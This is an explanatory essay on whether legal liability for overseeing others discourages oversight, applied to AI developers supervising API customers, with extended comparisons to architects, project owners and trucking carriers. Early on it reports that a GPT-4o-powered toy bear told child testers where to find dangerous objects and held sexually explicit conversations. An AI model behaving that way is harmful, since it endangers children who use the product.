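# Whether liability for supervising other parties' AI systems discourages safety oversight

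## How supervising another party's work can make a firm liable

Liability for oversight is the legal responsibility a firm takes on because it watches, checks or can stop what somebody else does. A property owner who inspects a builder's scaffolding may incur it, as may a company that audits a struggling borrower. Lawyers and economists have long worried that such rules discourage firms from inspecting, since a firm that never inspected may face less liability. The same worry now applies to AI. The companies that train large AI models (developers) sell access to thousands of deployers, the companies and people who build products on those models or use them. If monitoring those products exposes a developer to lawsuits, the developer may monitor them less. How far that happens depends on the exact rule and on the developer's other reasons to monitor.

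One such product was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore toymaker FoloToy that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to talk with children. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that the bear told its testers where to find dangerous objects and had sexually explicit conversations with them. *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?* (Bacon, 2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy took the bear off its website but was selling it again by the end of the month, after what it called a rigorous review of its safety modules.

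When a developer in OpenAI's position provides its model through an API, the model stays on the developer's servers, and the customer's product sends each question there and gets the answer back. The developer can therefore oversee the customer by logging the traffic, writing usage rules, questioning or auditing the customer, and cutting off its access (a shutdown right).

Developers may do little of this supervision. PIRG later tried signing up with five of them. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, while only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to build and whether it was for minors, Futurism reported in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. PIRG then built a simulated AI bear on three of the platforms, taking under 15 minutes each time. OpenAI had earlier maintained that toymakers were responsible for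 keeping minors safe. FoloToy still advertised OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, although OpenAI said its ban on FoloToy stood. The advertising may have been false, FoloToy may have regained access under another name, or it may have been running one of OpenAI's open-weights models, which anyone can download and OpenAI cannot withdraw.

OpenAI has since tightened one part of this. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), from 20 November 2026 intermediaries need OpenAI's approval to give other people direct access to its models, but an app that only builds a model into its own features does not need approval on that ground. A talking toy would presumably be exempt from this requirement. The number of customers also makes close supervision hard. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI models grew from about 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to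 more than 18,000 by the end of that year, as Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) note in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, and a customer who retrains a model on harmless data can accidentally weaken its safeguards.

### Four routes from oversight to liability

An employer is liable for an employee's mistakes because of their relationship, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and it does not ordinarily apply to a firm that hires an independent contractor. To tell contractors from employees, courts commonly use a right-to-control test, which asks how far the hiring firm may direct the way the work is done, as opposed to its result. Courts also look at who owns the tools, how the worker is paid and how long the arrangement lasts, but control usually matters most, and a right to direct the work can count even if the firm seldom uses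 it.

Suppose a shop pays a self-employed courier by the parcel, and the courier injures a cyclist. If the shop requires only delivery by noon, the cyclist will probably have to sue the courier alone. If the shop also fixes the route, sets a speed limit and checks both with a phone tracker, the cyclist's lawyer will cite each precaution as evidence that the courier is really an employee, which could make the shop liable too.

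Similar reasoning can apply when the supposed subordinate is another company. Cargill, a grain trader, financed a Minnesota grain elevator called Warren, which collapsed owing 86 farmers $2 million. In *A. Gay Jenson Farms Co. v. Cargill, Inc.* (1981), the Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld a jury's finding that Cargill had become Warren's principal, meaning the party on whose behalf and under whose control Warren acted, so Cargill owed the farmers their money. The court listed nine signs of control, including several things any careful overseer does, such as periodic checks and audits, regular recommendations by telephone, and the power to cut off funding. Audits alone would probably not have made Cargill liable. It also financed all of Warren's grain purchases, took 90% of its cash grain, and sent an official to supervise the elevator in the final days, and the court accepted that a creditor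 who merely vetoes some transactions does not become a principal. Still, a lawyer advising another lender will notice that the court counted audits as a sign of control.

Liability under other rules depends on how well the firm supervised. Under the rule of retained control, which *Foley v. Rust International* quotes from the Restatement of Torts (an influential summary of American case law), a party that hires a contractor but "retains the control of any part of the work" must use that control with reasonable care. According to the Restatement commentary that the Arizona Court of Appeals (1990) followed, the rule applies only if the hiring party keeps some say over how the contractor works, and a general right to stop the work, inspect it or receive reports is not enough. Esposito's *A Court's Silence Broken* describes a case in which the railroad Union Pacific could halt a contractor's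 work, remove unsafe workers and demand particular protective gear, and the court still found no retained control. But in *Miller v. DeWitt* (1967) the Illinois Supreme Court held that architects with the right to stop unsafe work could have a duty to use that right.

A shutdown right can thus have little effect on liability under one doctrine but help establish it under another, as Cargill's power over funding did. That uncertainty itself gives a developer a reason not to keep such a right.

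A firm can also be liable for carelessly performing a safety task that nobody required of it. In 1957 a construction hoist in Jacksonville, Florida, fell six floors, killing seven of the 19 workmen aboard. The contractor's insurer, American Mutual, had been sending a safety engineer to the site free of charge. A jury cleared the makers of the cable and the hoist, found the insurer liable for careless inspection, and awarded $1,569,400. An intermediate court threw out the award, but the Supreme Court of Illinois restored it in *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope Corp* (1964). Quoting the judge Benjamin Cardozo, the court said that a volunteer comes under "the duty of acting carefully, if he acts at all".

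The court drew partly on an old New Jersey case about an exploding boiler, in which the judges had observed that the insurer would have owed the victim nothing if it had never inspected. That reasoning gives insurers a perverse incentive not to inspect. The court also distinguished a case in which an insurer had visited once, only to set its premium, and had owed no duty to the workers. American Mutual's engineer, by contrast, returned repeatedly and wrote to the contractor about accident control, and the company advertised that its engineers made building sites safer. An insurer reading the decision could keep inspecting for its own purposes, but it had more reason to hesitate before offering help.

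Monitoring can also produce evidence against the firm that does it. Suppose a developer's staff sample a toymaker's logs in March, find a conversation about lighting matches, and write a memo. In June a child starts a fire. The developer can cite the memo as proof of diligence, but it may also help the family prove that the product was dangerous and that the developer knew, which opens the way to punitive damages on top of compensation. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) makes this argument about companies' investigations of their own products, and the same problem arises with logs of a customer's product. Staying ignorant protects a firm only partly, because courts often hold a party to what it should have known, though a firm can contest that claim more easily than its own memo.

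The remaining route to liability is technical control over a product after delivery. Under strict liability, a party pays for harm even if it took all reasonable care. American courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, but typically not to the maker of a dangerous object once the object has been sold or has otherwise left the maker's control, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. A maker of gas canisters gives up control when it sells them. But if a heater takes its temperature limits from the manufacturer over the internet, and the manufacturer can alter or disable it at any time, a victim can argue that it never fully left the manufacturer's control. The European Union has written a version of this argument into its product liability law. An AI model behind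 an API looks more like the heater because its developer can still change or disable it, whereas published weights look more like the canister.

### The duty to look

By contrast, negligence law can make a firm liable because it did not supervise. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a company that releases a powerful model without carefully checking how people might misuse it, or without reasonably effective safeguards, and a bad actor then uses the model to write a destructive computer worm. They think it plausible that the company would be liable under existing American law, but they are less sure how courts will treat harm caused through a third party. Some judges will call the harm foreseeable and let a jury decide, while others may shield the developer, as some have shielded gun manufacturers.

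Courts treat a departure from common safety practice as strong evidence of negligence. In the toy case, if four of five large developers ask a new customer almost nothing, a plaintiff can hardly argue that asking is customary. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to keep to narrow questions, such as whether a company used well-established safety techniques. Weil prefers strict liability because it would make developers weigh every precaution against the full cost of the harm. Ramakrishnan thinks this underrates negligence, which in principle can cover even the decision to release a model. If Weil is right, a developer that never monitors its customers may run little risk of liability until most of its competitors start doing so.

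### A worked example

Suppose a deployer's product could cause $10 million in harm. Without oversight by the developer, the chance of that harm is 4%, so the expected harm is $400,000. Oversight costs $20,000 and lowers the chance to 1%, which reduces the expected harm to $100,000. Counting everyone's costs, oversight is worthwhile because it prevents $300,000 of expected harm for $20,000. A developer concerned only with money, however, would count only its own costs.

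| When the developer is liable | Its expected cost without oversight | Its expected cost with oversight | Cheaper choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Only if it oversees | $0 | $120,000 | Do not oversee |
| Either way | $400,000 | $120,000 | Oversee |
| Never | $0 | $20,000 | Do not oversee |
| Only for an unreasonable failure to oversee | $400,000 | $20,000 | Oversee |

Where the developer is liable only if it oversees, overseeing costs it $20,000 plus the remaining $100,000 of expected damages. Where it is liable either way, overseeing still costs $120,000, but the developer now does it because not overseeing would cost more. Its choice therefore depends on the difference between what it pays if it oversees and what it pays if it doesn't, rather than on the level of liability. A complaint that a rule exposes overseers to large damages is incomplete unless it also considers what a firm that doesn't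 oversee would owe under that rule. The bottom row shows negligence working as intended, assuming the court recognises reasonable oversight and charges the developer nothing for harm that occurs despite it.

Immunity, the third row, removes the $100,000 penalty for looking, but the firm must still spend $20,000 to look, and nothing offsets that cost. Several American states have given insurers roughly this kind of immunity for safety inspections. A 1972 Michigan statute, at issue in *Garrett v. International Insurance* (Michigan Court of Appeals, 1976), covers the "furnishing of, or failure to furnish" such inspections. Iowa's immunity for insurers and their inspectors survived a constitutional challenge, according to LexisNexis's *Constitutional Challenge to Provision Granting Carrier Immunity for Faulty Inspections is Unsuccessful* (2019). In Illinois, where the hoist case had made an insurer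 pay, an appellate court later applied immunity to safety inspectors sued by a paraplegic worker for allegedly missing the need for a guardrail, according to WorkCompWriter's *Illinois Safety Inspectors Are Immune from Tort Liability for Negligent Inspection* (2012). A workers' compensation insurer has its own reason to inspect, since it pays the claims when workers get hurt. A developer's reputation or contracts might give it a comparable reason, but that has to be checked separately.

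The table also assumes that victims can prove their case equally well whether or not the developer kept watch, which is often untrue. Take the rule under which the developer is liable either way, and suppose that every victim can prove the cause of the harm with the developer's logs, but only some can without them. Looking still costs $120,000. Not looking costs $400,000 multiplied by the share of victims who succeed, which is less than $120,000 if that share is under 30%. The developer then saves money by not looking, even though the rule seems neutral. Ramakrishnan raises a similar objection to solving the problem with strict liability, which is that it makes evidence of a product's harm more costly for the company to acquire.

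### Telling a chilling effect from a prediction

A chilling effect occurs when a firm avoids lawful and useful conduct because it fears the legal consequences. Affected industries tend to predict one when a court widens liability. In the Cargill case, two associations of grain dealers and a bank supported the company, and the Supreme Court of Minnesota heard a warning that lenders would stop financing country elevators. The court replied that its decision gave no cause for such concern because Cargill was not an ordinary lender. These statements are not evidence of how lenders behaved after the decision.

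Evidence that liability discourages oversight would start with a change in conduct, such as fewer site visits, less detailed logs, or a firm giving up its right to shut a system down. New contract wording is weaker evidence, because a firm can strike out the word "supervise" and go on supervising. Researchers would then need to compare the change with conduct at similar firms not covered by the liability rule over the same years, and rule out other explanations, such as cost, a shift in the market, or a change in what people record.

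In the 1980s, after several large manufacturing plants had received multimillion-dollar fines for faulty record-keeping, injury reports at other plants more than doubled, according to the law firm Emery Reddy. Managers may have begun recording more injuries, so the increase doesn't show that enforcement made factories more dangerous. To get round this problem, a research team including Michael Toffel studied inspections that California's safety agency had assigned at random. The team used workers' compensation claims to compare injury rates at inspected workplaces with those at uninspected ones, from four years before the inspections to four years after.

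By that standard, the thin sign-up questions that PIRG encountered are weak evidence about the effect of liability. Developers could ask so little because they are afraid to learn too much about their customers, or equally because they want new customers to start paying within minutes. PIRG's test also has no data from before the legal risk arose for comparison. And Anthropic, an American company subject to much the same law as the other four, did ask substantive questions.

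## Architects and project owners on construction sites

Construction has a longer record on this question than AI does. For about half a century, the standard American building contract let the architect stop a contractor's work. After injured workers began suing architects who had not used that power, the architects' professional association gradually removed it from the contract between 1961 and 1970. But by the early 2000s, some large project owners (the companies and public bodies that pay for buildings) were taking an active part in site safety, and most of those kept the right to stop work.

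### The gymnasium roof in Maroa, Illinois

By April 1959 the school district in Maroa had hired two architects, Lyle DeWitt and Russell Amdal, to enlarge its high school gymnasium. They drew the plans, and the district hired Fisher-Stoune as the general contractor. The job involved removing a wall, a large truss and two steel columns that held up the west end of the old roof. The roof needed temporary support until a new truss was in place, but the architects did not specify what kind of support to use.

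Fisher-Stoune's superintendent, Byron Beals, chose four towers of tubular steel scaffolding, one under each of the old roof's four trusses. The manufacturer's limit was 5,000 pounds per leg, or 20,000 pounds per tower, according to the Illinois Appellate Court's *Miller v. DeWitt* (1965). Beals could not see the concrete in the roof and assumed the roof was normal. A man from the architects' office was there while Beals was deciding where to put the towers. The school's acting superintendent talked to both men about placing the towers where they would interfere least with use of the gymnasium, which continued until the day before the accident. Nobody in the architects' office calculated beforehand whether the towers could hold the roof. DeWitt's office did the calculation afterwards, and DeWitt testified that the towers were strong enough.

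On 3 May 1960, a crew of ironworkers was moving a roof's weight onto towers. Two trusses were resting on the towers by about 11 a.m. and a third by about 2 p.m. At about 3 p.m., Ellis Furry knocked out the last bolt holding the fourth truss to its column, and the roof came down. The rush of air and a flapping tarpaulin knocked Harold Miller into the new part of the building. Donald Engel fell to the ground with the roof. Furry was pinned under the steel. Rescuers cut it away with a torch while pouring buckets of water on his leg to keep it from burning.

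The three men received workers' compensation from Fisher-Stoune, so Illinois law barred them from suing it. They sued the architects and the school district instead. A jury cleared the district but found against the architects, awarding $30,000 to Miller, $90,000 to Furry and $5,000 to Engel.

DeWitt and Amdal appealed, supported by several architects' associations. They argued that a supervising architect only has to ensure that the finished building matches the plans, and has neither the right nor the duty to control the contractor's methods. The Illinois Supreme Court acknowledged that this was the general rule for a duty to "supervise the work".

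The court ruled against the architects after reading the two contracts together. The architects had "general supervision and direction of the work" and could stop it when necessary for the proper execution of the construction contract. That contract required Fisher-Stoune to take all necessary safety precautions and provide any shoring needed for safety. Unsafe shoring would therefore breach the contract, and the architects could stop the work to prevent the breach. The court held that if they knew, or with reasonable care should have known, that the shoring was unsafe, they had "the right and corresponding duty to stop the work". They did not have to choose the contractor's method, but shoring up a roof was such a large and obviously hazardous part of the job that a jury could find them negligent for failing to inspect the shoring.

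The right to stop the work also made the architects liable under the Structural Work Act, an Illinois statute on the safety of construction workers. The Act applied to anyone "having charge of" the work, and in *Miller v. DeWitt* (1967) the Illinois Supreme Court held that people who could halt dangerous work had charge of it. A later Illinois decision described the right to stop the work as the "key aspect of control" in *Miller*.

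The Supreme Court helped the architects in one respect, by reviving their claim for reimbursement from the contractor, Fisher-Stoune, which the trial judge had dismissed. A jury could find that the contractor had actively caused the injuries by using bad methods, and that the architects were only passively at fault for failing to stop it. The contractor would then have to reimburse them. An architect reading the decision could therefore hope to recover the cost from the contractor, but only after a second dispute and only if the contractor had the money.

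The ruling seemed to encourage architects to inspect, but it could also lead them to give up the power to stop the work. DeWitt and Amdal would probably have been safer from liability if they had inspected the towers. But an architect chooses which contract to sign before choosing how closely to inspect. In the previous section's example, oversight costs $20,000 and an unreasonable failure to oversee costs $400,000 in expected damages. An architect bound by the Maroa clause does best to inspect, while one whose contract omits the clause saves the $20,000 and owes nothing for failing to stop the work.

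### How the standard contract changed

The clause in Maroa that gave DeWitt and Amdal authority to stop the work was standard wording. It appears word for word in *The General Conditions Of The Contract* (1918), published by the American Institute of Architects (AIA), which has issued general conditions for building contracts since 1911. The industry uses these forms more or less as printed. An unpublished survey of users in Northern California and Wisconsin found that they left most of the text alone but occasionally changed sensitive clauses, including those on the architect's responsibility.

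The AIA began cutting back the architect's role on site before the Illinois courts had said anything about Maroa.

| Year | In the courts | In the AIA's general conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | A federal court lets a contractor sue a supervising architect (*United States v. Rogers & Rogers*) | The architect may "supervise" construction and stop the work |
| 1960 | Arkansas's highest court upholds a judgment against architects (*Erhart v. Hummonds*) | |
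| 1961 | Louisiana's highest court clears architects whom two lower courts had held liable (*Day*) | The architect's supervisory authority goes |
| 1963 | | The architect makes periodic visits and need not inspect exhaustively or continuously |
| 1965 | The Illinois Appellate Court upholds the Maroa verdicts | |
| 1966 | | The contractor alone is responsible for methods, and the architect is not responsible for safety precautions |
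| 1967 | Illinois and Utah hold that a right to stop the work can carry a duty to do so | |
| 1970 | | The power to stop the work passes from the architect to the owner |

*Miller v. DeWitt* cannot have caused the changes of 1961, 1963 or 1966. Snodgrass's *Defending design professionals* attributes the 1961 revision to the decline of an older protection called privity of contract. Architects sign contracts with owners, and for many years courts let only the owner sue them over their work. *Rogers & Rogers* began to remove that protection. The judge reasoned from the "position and authority of a supervising architect", so courts tied the new liability to supervisory power from the start. An architects' association trying to limit that liability would naturally begin with the word "supervise".

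*How have the architect's responsibilities changed?* (Wolfe, 2012) describes a boiler explosion that killed Willie Day, a subcontractor's employee, in March 1956 at a tuberculosis hospital under construction in Greenwell Springs, Louisiana. The specifications called for a thermostat and a pressure relief valve on the boiler, but the subcontractor had fitted them to a storage tank. It then ran a preliminary test without telling the architects that the system was ready for inspection. In *Day v. National US Radiator Corporation*, the trial court still held the architects liable and excused every other defendant. The court of appeal increased the damages. Both courts faulted the architects for not inspecting the installation and for approving drawings that showed no relief valve.

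The Supreme Court of Louisiana reversed the decision in 1961, holding that the architects' job was to check before final acceptance that the owner was getting the building it had paid for. According to Wolfe, the AIA reissued its conditions in 1963 with a smaller role for the architect, even though the architects in *Day* had won. That is plausible, because two courts had by then blamed an architect for an explosion in equipment that the architect did not know anyone was testing. A firm deciding how much risk to accept would consider the years of litigation as well as the final judgment.

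Wolfe also explains that the AIA went further in 1970 because courts had kept holding architects liable despite the new disclaimers, since the power to stop the work seemed to leave them in control of the project. The Maroa contracts predated those disclaimers, so the Illinois decision did not test them, but it did rely on the power to stop the work. A Utah decision of the same year about an unsafe trench, *Nauman v. Harold K. Beecher & Associates*, also relied on that power. The court accepted that the contractor alone controlled the method of construction, but held that the architect had to stop the work if it knew or should have known that the trench was unsafe.

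### Whether fear of liability was the reason

There is good evidence that the American Institute of Architects (AIA) revised its standard forms to limit architects' liability. In *The Architectural Profession Responds to Construction Management and Design-Build*, Sweet (1983) writes that the AIA changed its contracts between architect and client in 1961 to protect architects' fees and reduce their liability, though this lowered the site architect's status. Justin Sweet, a law professor at Berkeley, had watched the AIA draft a later edition of the general conditions, a companion form. In 1997, a federal appeals court noted that the AIA had modified the general conditions specifically to avoid liability for the safety of employees and the public, according to *Legal Affairs Section*, a column for civil engineers.

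A rival explanation is that architects were giving up powers they hardly used. It appears in the short comic play that opens Sweet's article, in which the architect Frank Lloyd Wright returns from the dead and visits a modern practice. The firm's risk analyst, an invented character called T. Bottom Line, tells him that "periodic observations" had to replace "general supervision of the work" because workers were suing. Line adds that the forms only removed "powers which architects didn't use much anyway", such as removing the contractor's superintendent and stopping the work. Wright answers that he used to shut down a botched job until the builders shaped up. Neither speech is evidence of what architects did. Sweet may well have heard the argument from real practitioners, but he offers no count of how often architects stopped work before 1970.

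If the argument is right, the change reduced safety less than it appears to have. But a power can have effects without anyone formally using it, as the later history of the Utah case suggests. In September 1963 the architect, the contractor and city representatives met after numerous complaints about the job. The contractor's foreman seemed to have little experience of excavation. *Nauman v. Harold K. Beecher & Associates* (1970) records the architect saying, "We have got to get a new foreman." The contractor agreed, and also agreed to stop work on the tunnel until he found a competent one. A count of formal stop-work orders would not include that agreement. One case cannot show whether the contractor would have agreed as readily if the architect had held no power to stop the job.

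Other pressures also reduced architects' control over construction sites. Buildings had become more complicated, and Snodgrass argues that architects had already handed daily control to contractors and specialist subcontractors. Contractors also wanted less interference. Their main trade association, the Associated General Contractors, had been asking the AIA to remove the architect's power to dismiss the contractor's superintendent, and the AIA did so in 1976. Sweet observes that the request happened to suit the AIA's programme of reducing architects' control and their liability. From the early 1970s, clients were also hearing a lot about construction managers, a new kind of professional who scheduled the trades, estimated costs and could run a site safety programme.

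Growing complexity is a good reason for architects to stop telling contractors how to build, but a weak one for giving the power to stop the work to the owner, who often knows less about scaffolding than the architect does. Liability explains that transfer better, since the AIA was writing forms to protect architects and courts had been treating the power to stop the work as a sign of control.

Besides trying to limit architects' liability, the AIA was competing with contractors for work and prestige. When it published contracts for projects with a construction manager in 1980, it kept the architect in the dominant position, accepting some legal risk so that architects would not lose work and prestige to contractors. As Sweet points out, this could expose architects to the very liability that the association had spent years trying to avoid.

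### What the new wording achieved

In most states the new wording seems to have worked. It protected the architect in a recent Louisiana case much like Maroa, the 1967 Illinois case in which the contract's wording had made the architects liable for a collapse. Bonilla, a subcontractor's employee, was hurt during demolition work when an entire vault collapsed. WSHB's *Louisiana Supreme Court Affirms No Duty of Architect to Subcontractor's Employee* recounts his lawyers' arguments that the architect had agreed to oversee the work and report deviations from the design, and that it owed him a duty of care in any case. But the contract stated that the architect's periodic visits and observations "shall not be construed as supervision". The court held that the express terms of the contract determined the architect's duty, and Bonilla lost, according to ConstructionRisk's *Architect not responsible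 for site safety* (2024).

Courts elsewhere have reached similar results for engineers. In *Krieger v. J. E. Greiner Co* (1978), the Supreme Court of Maryland held that engineers supervising the building of a bridge were not made responsible for safety precautions by their contracts, although it gave the plaintiffs a chance to restate their claim. Mississippi's highest court ruled in 2019 that an engineer has no duty to warn of dangerous conditions on a site unless the engineer has taken on responsibility for safety, by contract or by conduct. The contract in that case contained a supervision clause, but the court decided that the more specific provisions making the contractor responsible for safety outweighed it, according to Anderson's *Engineer's Duty to Warn Contractor of Dangerous Roof Conditions*.

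Pennsylvania has gone further and removed much of the legal risk of discovering a hazard. A claimant there relied on a New Jersey case, *Carvalho v. Toll Brothers*, to argue that an engineer who actually knew of a danger had to act on it, even if the contract made the contractor responsible for safety. The court refused to base a duty on knowledge alone, ConstructionRisk (2011) reports. This helps oversight by letting engineers visit a site without fearing that whatever they find will create liability, but it also lets them notice an unsafe trench and say nothing.

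The phrase "or by conduct" leaves some risk in place. ConstructionRisk lists seven factors that can extend a designer's liability beyond the contract, including actual supervision of the work, constant participation in site activities, taking responsibility for safety practices, and the right to stop the work. An architect whose contract promises only observation is therefore safest from liability if they only observe. In *Architectural Services During Construction*, O'Connor (2012), writing from inside a large architecture firm, similarly advises defining the architect's duties clearly and keeping the services within them. An architect who goes beyond the contract by correcting the scaffolding every morning has a weaker defence, even if they mean to make the site safer.

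Fear of this effect has influenced at least one court. In 2016 a Maryland appeals court refused to let a contractor sue a project's engineer for negligence. It reasoned that exposing engineers to such claims would "create a chilling effect" on their neutrality and their ability to communicate, especially about public safety. Anderson's *Engineer's Exposure to Contractor Claims* contrasts this with some Ohio cases from the 1990s, in which a designer who supervised the work or issued stop-work orders could become liable as if it had a contract with the contractor. The Maryland dispute involved a contractor's financial losses and no injuries, so it is weak evidence of how the court would treat an injured worker. The judges were also predicting how engineers would behave, much as the grain dealers in the Cargill case predicted how lenders would.

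### Whether architects look less

The AIA's current advice, *Site safety* (2025), contributed by the insurance firm Victor O. Schinnerer, tells an architect who recognises a danger to report it in writing, with the date, the condition and the person notified. If the danger is serious or recurs, the architect should report it to the client, "who retains the power to stop the work". If it is imminent, the architect should act at once. *Site safety* adds that courts routinely find that reasonable action to prevent an injury does not make the architect permanently responsible for site safety.

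That reassurance gives architects one less reason to stay silent, but getting dangerous work stopped takes longer than it used to. In Maroa, about four hours passed between the first two trusses settling on their towers and the collapse. An architect who doubted the towers at noon could have ordered the crew to stop. Under the modern form, the same architect could only warn the contractor and telephone the school district, and would need one of them to act.

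Architects also have reasons to visit sites that are unrelated to injuries. They certify the contractor's requests for payment, and an owner can sue an architect who certifies bad work. O'Connor describes a contractor who installed insulation too close to recessed lights, which caused a fire. A court found the architect negligent for approving payment without paying attention to how the insulation was installed, even though the architect was not responsible for construction methods under the contract. Architects therefore still have a legal reason to inspect for quality, while the law discourages them from taking charge of safety. An architect who checks the steel will also walk past the scaffolding, so the two overlap in practice.

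*Construction site safety role* describes architects' and engineers' responsibilities for site safety as unsettled, after several prominent lawsuits and rulings by the federal workplace safety agency had held them responsible for accidents. One of the main textbooks on construction safety, published in 1987, did not mention their role. *Role of Designers in Construction Worker Safety*, a 1992 survey of major American design firms, starts by observing that people often treat safety as the contractor's business alone, although design decisions may largely determine how safe a project is. If fear of lawsuits keeps designers out of safety altogether, it could therefore make a project less safe before anyone reaches the site. However, a railing or anchor point missing from a drawing is harder to attribute to fear of liability than a deleted contract clause, because designers may never have learned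 to think about how workers will build what they draw.

By the previous section's standard, the evidence is strong on why architects' contracts changed and what changed in them, but weak on whether architects then behaved differently. The AIA gave up a real power, largely to reduce liability, and most of the industry used its forms. Nobody seems to have compared the number or quality of architects' site visits before and after 1961, or injury rates on projects under the old and new forms. Such a comparison would be hard to make now because Congress created the federal workplace safety agency in 1970, the same year architects lost the power to stop the work, so any later change in injuries would have at least two possible causes.

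### Owners and retained control

Under the 1970 form, owners kept the power that architects had given up. Under the rule of retained control, described earlier, that power does not usually make an owner liable unless the owner also keeps a say in how the contractor works. *Reber Ex Rel. Industrial Commission v. Chandler High School District 202*, a 1970 Arizona case, states the test in terms that apply to both owners and architects.

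In *Funk v. General Motors* (1974), the owner crossed this line. General Motors had acted as its own architect and kept unusually close control of a construction project, and the Supreme Court of Michigan held it liable to a subcontractor's employee who fell. Union Pacific, in the case mentioned in the previous section, did not cross the line, even though it had the power to halt the work. An owner's lawyer could reasonably conclude that it is fairly safe to keep a broad right to stop dangerous work but risky to give detailed instructions about how to do the work. The rule may therefore discourage close technical involvement more than oversight in general. That can still matter for safety, because a useful intervention may have to be specific. At Maroa, it might have been telling Beals to add a fifth tower.

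The AIA's form also offers owners some protection. Under AIA (2007), an owner may stop the work if the contractor fails to correct defective work or repeatedly departs from the contract, but this right "shall not give rise to a duty" to use it for the benefit of the contractor or anyone else. That wording counters the reasoning in *Miller v. DeWitt*, which turned a right into a duty. A court could decide that the clause does not bind an injured worker, who did not sign the contract. But where courts look to the contract to determine duties, as Louisiana's did, the clause should help the owner. It also shows that a drafter can try to keep the right to stop work while disclaiming a duty to use it. For architects, the AIA had instead moved that power elsewhere.

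The main evidence on what owners do about construction safety comes from Huang and Hinze (2006), who conducted 81 interviews and analysed 59 projects. The projects had a median injury rate of 1.48, compared with about 7.8 for the construction industry. Rates of this kind normally count recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people. Owners had the authority to stop work on 56 of the 59 projects (94.9%).

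Huang and Hinze then compared injury rates on projects with and without certain owner practices, and concluded that owners can improve safety by involving themselves in it. The conclusion is plausible, but the study supports it only weakly. The typical project in the sample had about a fifth of the industry's injury rate, so these were unusually safe sites. Owners who agree to be interviewed about safety are probably prouder of their record than those who don't. An owner who cares about safety may also hire better contractors, pay them more and allow them more time, any of which could reduce injuries even if the owner never visited the site.

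The study also counted differences as statistically significant at the 0.10 level, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05. At that level, about two of every 20 practices with no effect would appear to have one.

The figure on stop-work authority is the most relevant one here. It shows that these owners were willing to hold a power that the architects had given up. It is also the least informative about injuries, because only three projects lacked that authority, too few to judge with much confidence whether having it made a site safer. The study did not measure each owner's legal exposure, so it cannot show whether liability worried them. Owners in states with a strict rule on retained control might have behaved differently from those in states with a lenient rule, but the study was not designed to test this.

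### Why the two groups diverged

Architects had little to lose by withdrawing from supervision. They earn a fee for design and administration, and an accident on site costs them little unless somebody sues. Their own association, the AIA, also wrote the contract. Sweet estimated that the AIA held roughly 70 to 80% of the bargaining chips when it negotiated a later edition of the general conditions with the contractors' association, and at one stage it was ready to publish without the contractors' endorsement. A small group of drafters could therefore reduce the whole profession's liability without individual architects having to persuade clients to accept unusual terms.

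An owner has more to lose from an accident than an architect does. Work stops, the building opens late, and contractors who pay more for insurance eventually charge more for their work. An owner of a refinery or a factory may also have its own employees working beside the contractor's. And an owner can't walk away from the project as easily as an architect can leave the scaffolding to somebody else, because it will own the result. These are commercial reasons to oversee safety, and they would exist even without liability for retained control.

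Liability itself may have pushed owners in the same direction. Huang and Hinze report that lawsuits were among the pressures that drew owners into safety. The history of the AIA's forms shows architects responding differently, which makes sense because the two groups could expect different consequences if they stayed away. A worker who can't sue the employer looks for another defendant, and a large company that owns the site is an obvious one. If owners expect such suits whether or not they supervise, the cheapest response may be to prevent the accident. This matches the row of the worked example in which the overseer is liable either way and is better off overseeing. Once their contracts had disclaimed everything else, the architects were closer to the first row, in which only those who oversee are liable.

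The comparison is imperfect. In Maroa the jury cleared the owner, a school district, and held the architects liable, even though the school's acting superintendent had joined in discussing where to put the towers. The Supreme Court let the verdict stand because the parties disputed the evidence on whether the district was in charge of the work. An owner reading *Miller v. DeWitt* in 1967 might have concluded that the safest course was to hire an architect and keep quiet. That became harder three years later, when the standard form gave the owner the power to stop the work.

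An AI developer resembles both architects and project owners in some ways. It usually writes its own terms of service, as the AIA wrote its standard contract forms, so it can disclaim responsibility for its customers' products without much negotiation. But a developer that provides a model through an API keeps running it for as long as the customer's product is in use, and a public failure can damage the developer's business, as a delayed refinery damages its owner's. The record in construction suggests that such a developer would be more likely to give up oversight if doing so reliably ended its liability than if victims could still sue it.

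## Trucking companies and the safety of independent drivers

An American trucking company, or carrier, is responsible for crashes by the drivers who haul freight under its licence, however little it supervises them. Unlike the architects, it can't avoid liability by leaving safety to somebody else. But close supervision creates a separate legal risk for the many carriers that use owner-operators, who own their trucks and work as independent contractors. If a carrier requires cameras in their cabs and coaches them on the footage, a court may take that as a sign that they are its employees.

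Carriers and their lawyers argue that this risk keeps safety equipment out of owner-operators' trucks, and at least 12 states have passed laws to remove it. Lawyers do advise carriers to be careful. But supporters of these laws in Wisconsin and Texas did not show legislators how many carriers had withheld this equipment, or compare what carriers did before and after a state passed such a law.

### How a camera becomes evidence of employment

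An owner-operator typically leases the truck to a carrier. Federal rules require the lease to give the carrier "exclusive possession, control, and use of the equipment", but they add that this requirement is not meant to affect whether the driver is a contractor, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2026) points out. The carrier must control the truck but still has a reason to limit its control over the driver.

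Misclassification means treating a worker as an independent contractor when the worker is legally an employee. In some states, such as Tennessee, the main consideration is the right to control the work, according to National Law Review's *Rethinking the 1099* (2026). Federal wage law uses a broader test of whether the worker depends economically on the company or runs a separate business, though control is still one of the most important factors. Courts and agencies look at who chooses the loads and hours, whether the driver can work for competitors, and who bears the costs.

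An owner-operator who sues for unpaid wages can therefore cite the camera, the coaching calls and the safety course as evidence that the carrier directs how its drivers drive, much as the injured cyclist could use the shop's phone tracker. The carrier will answer that any sensible business insists that its contractors work safely.

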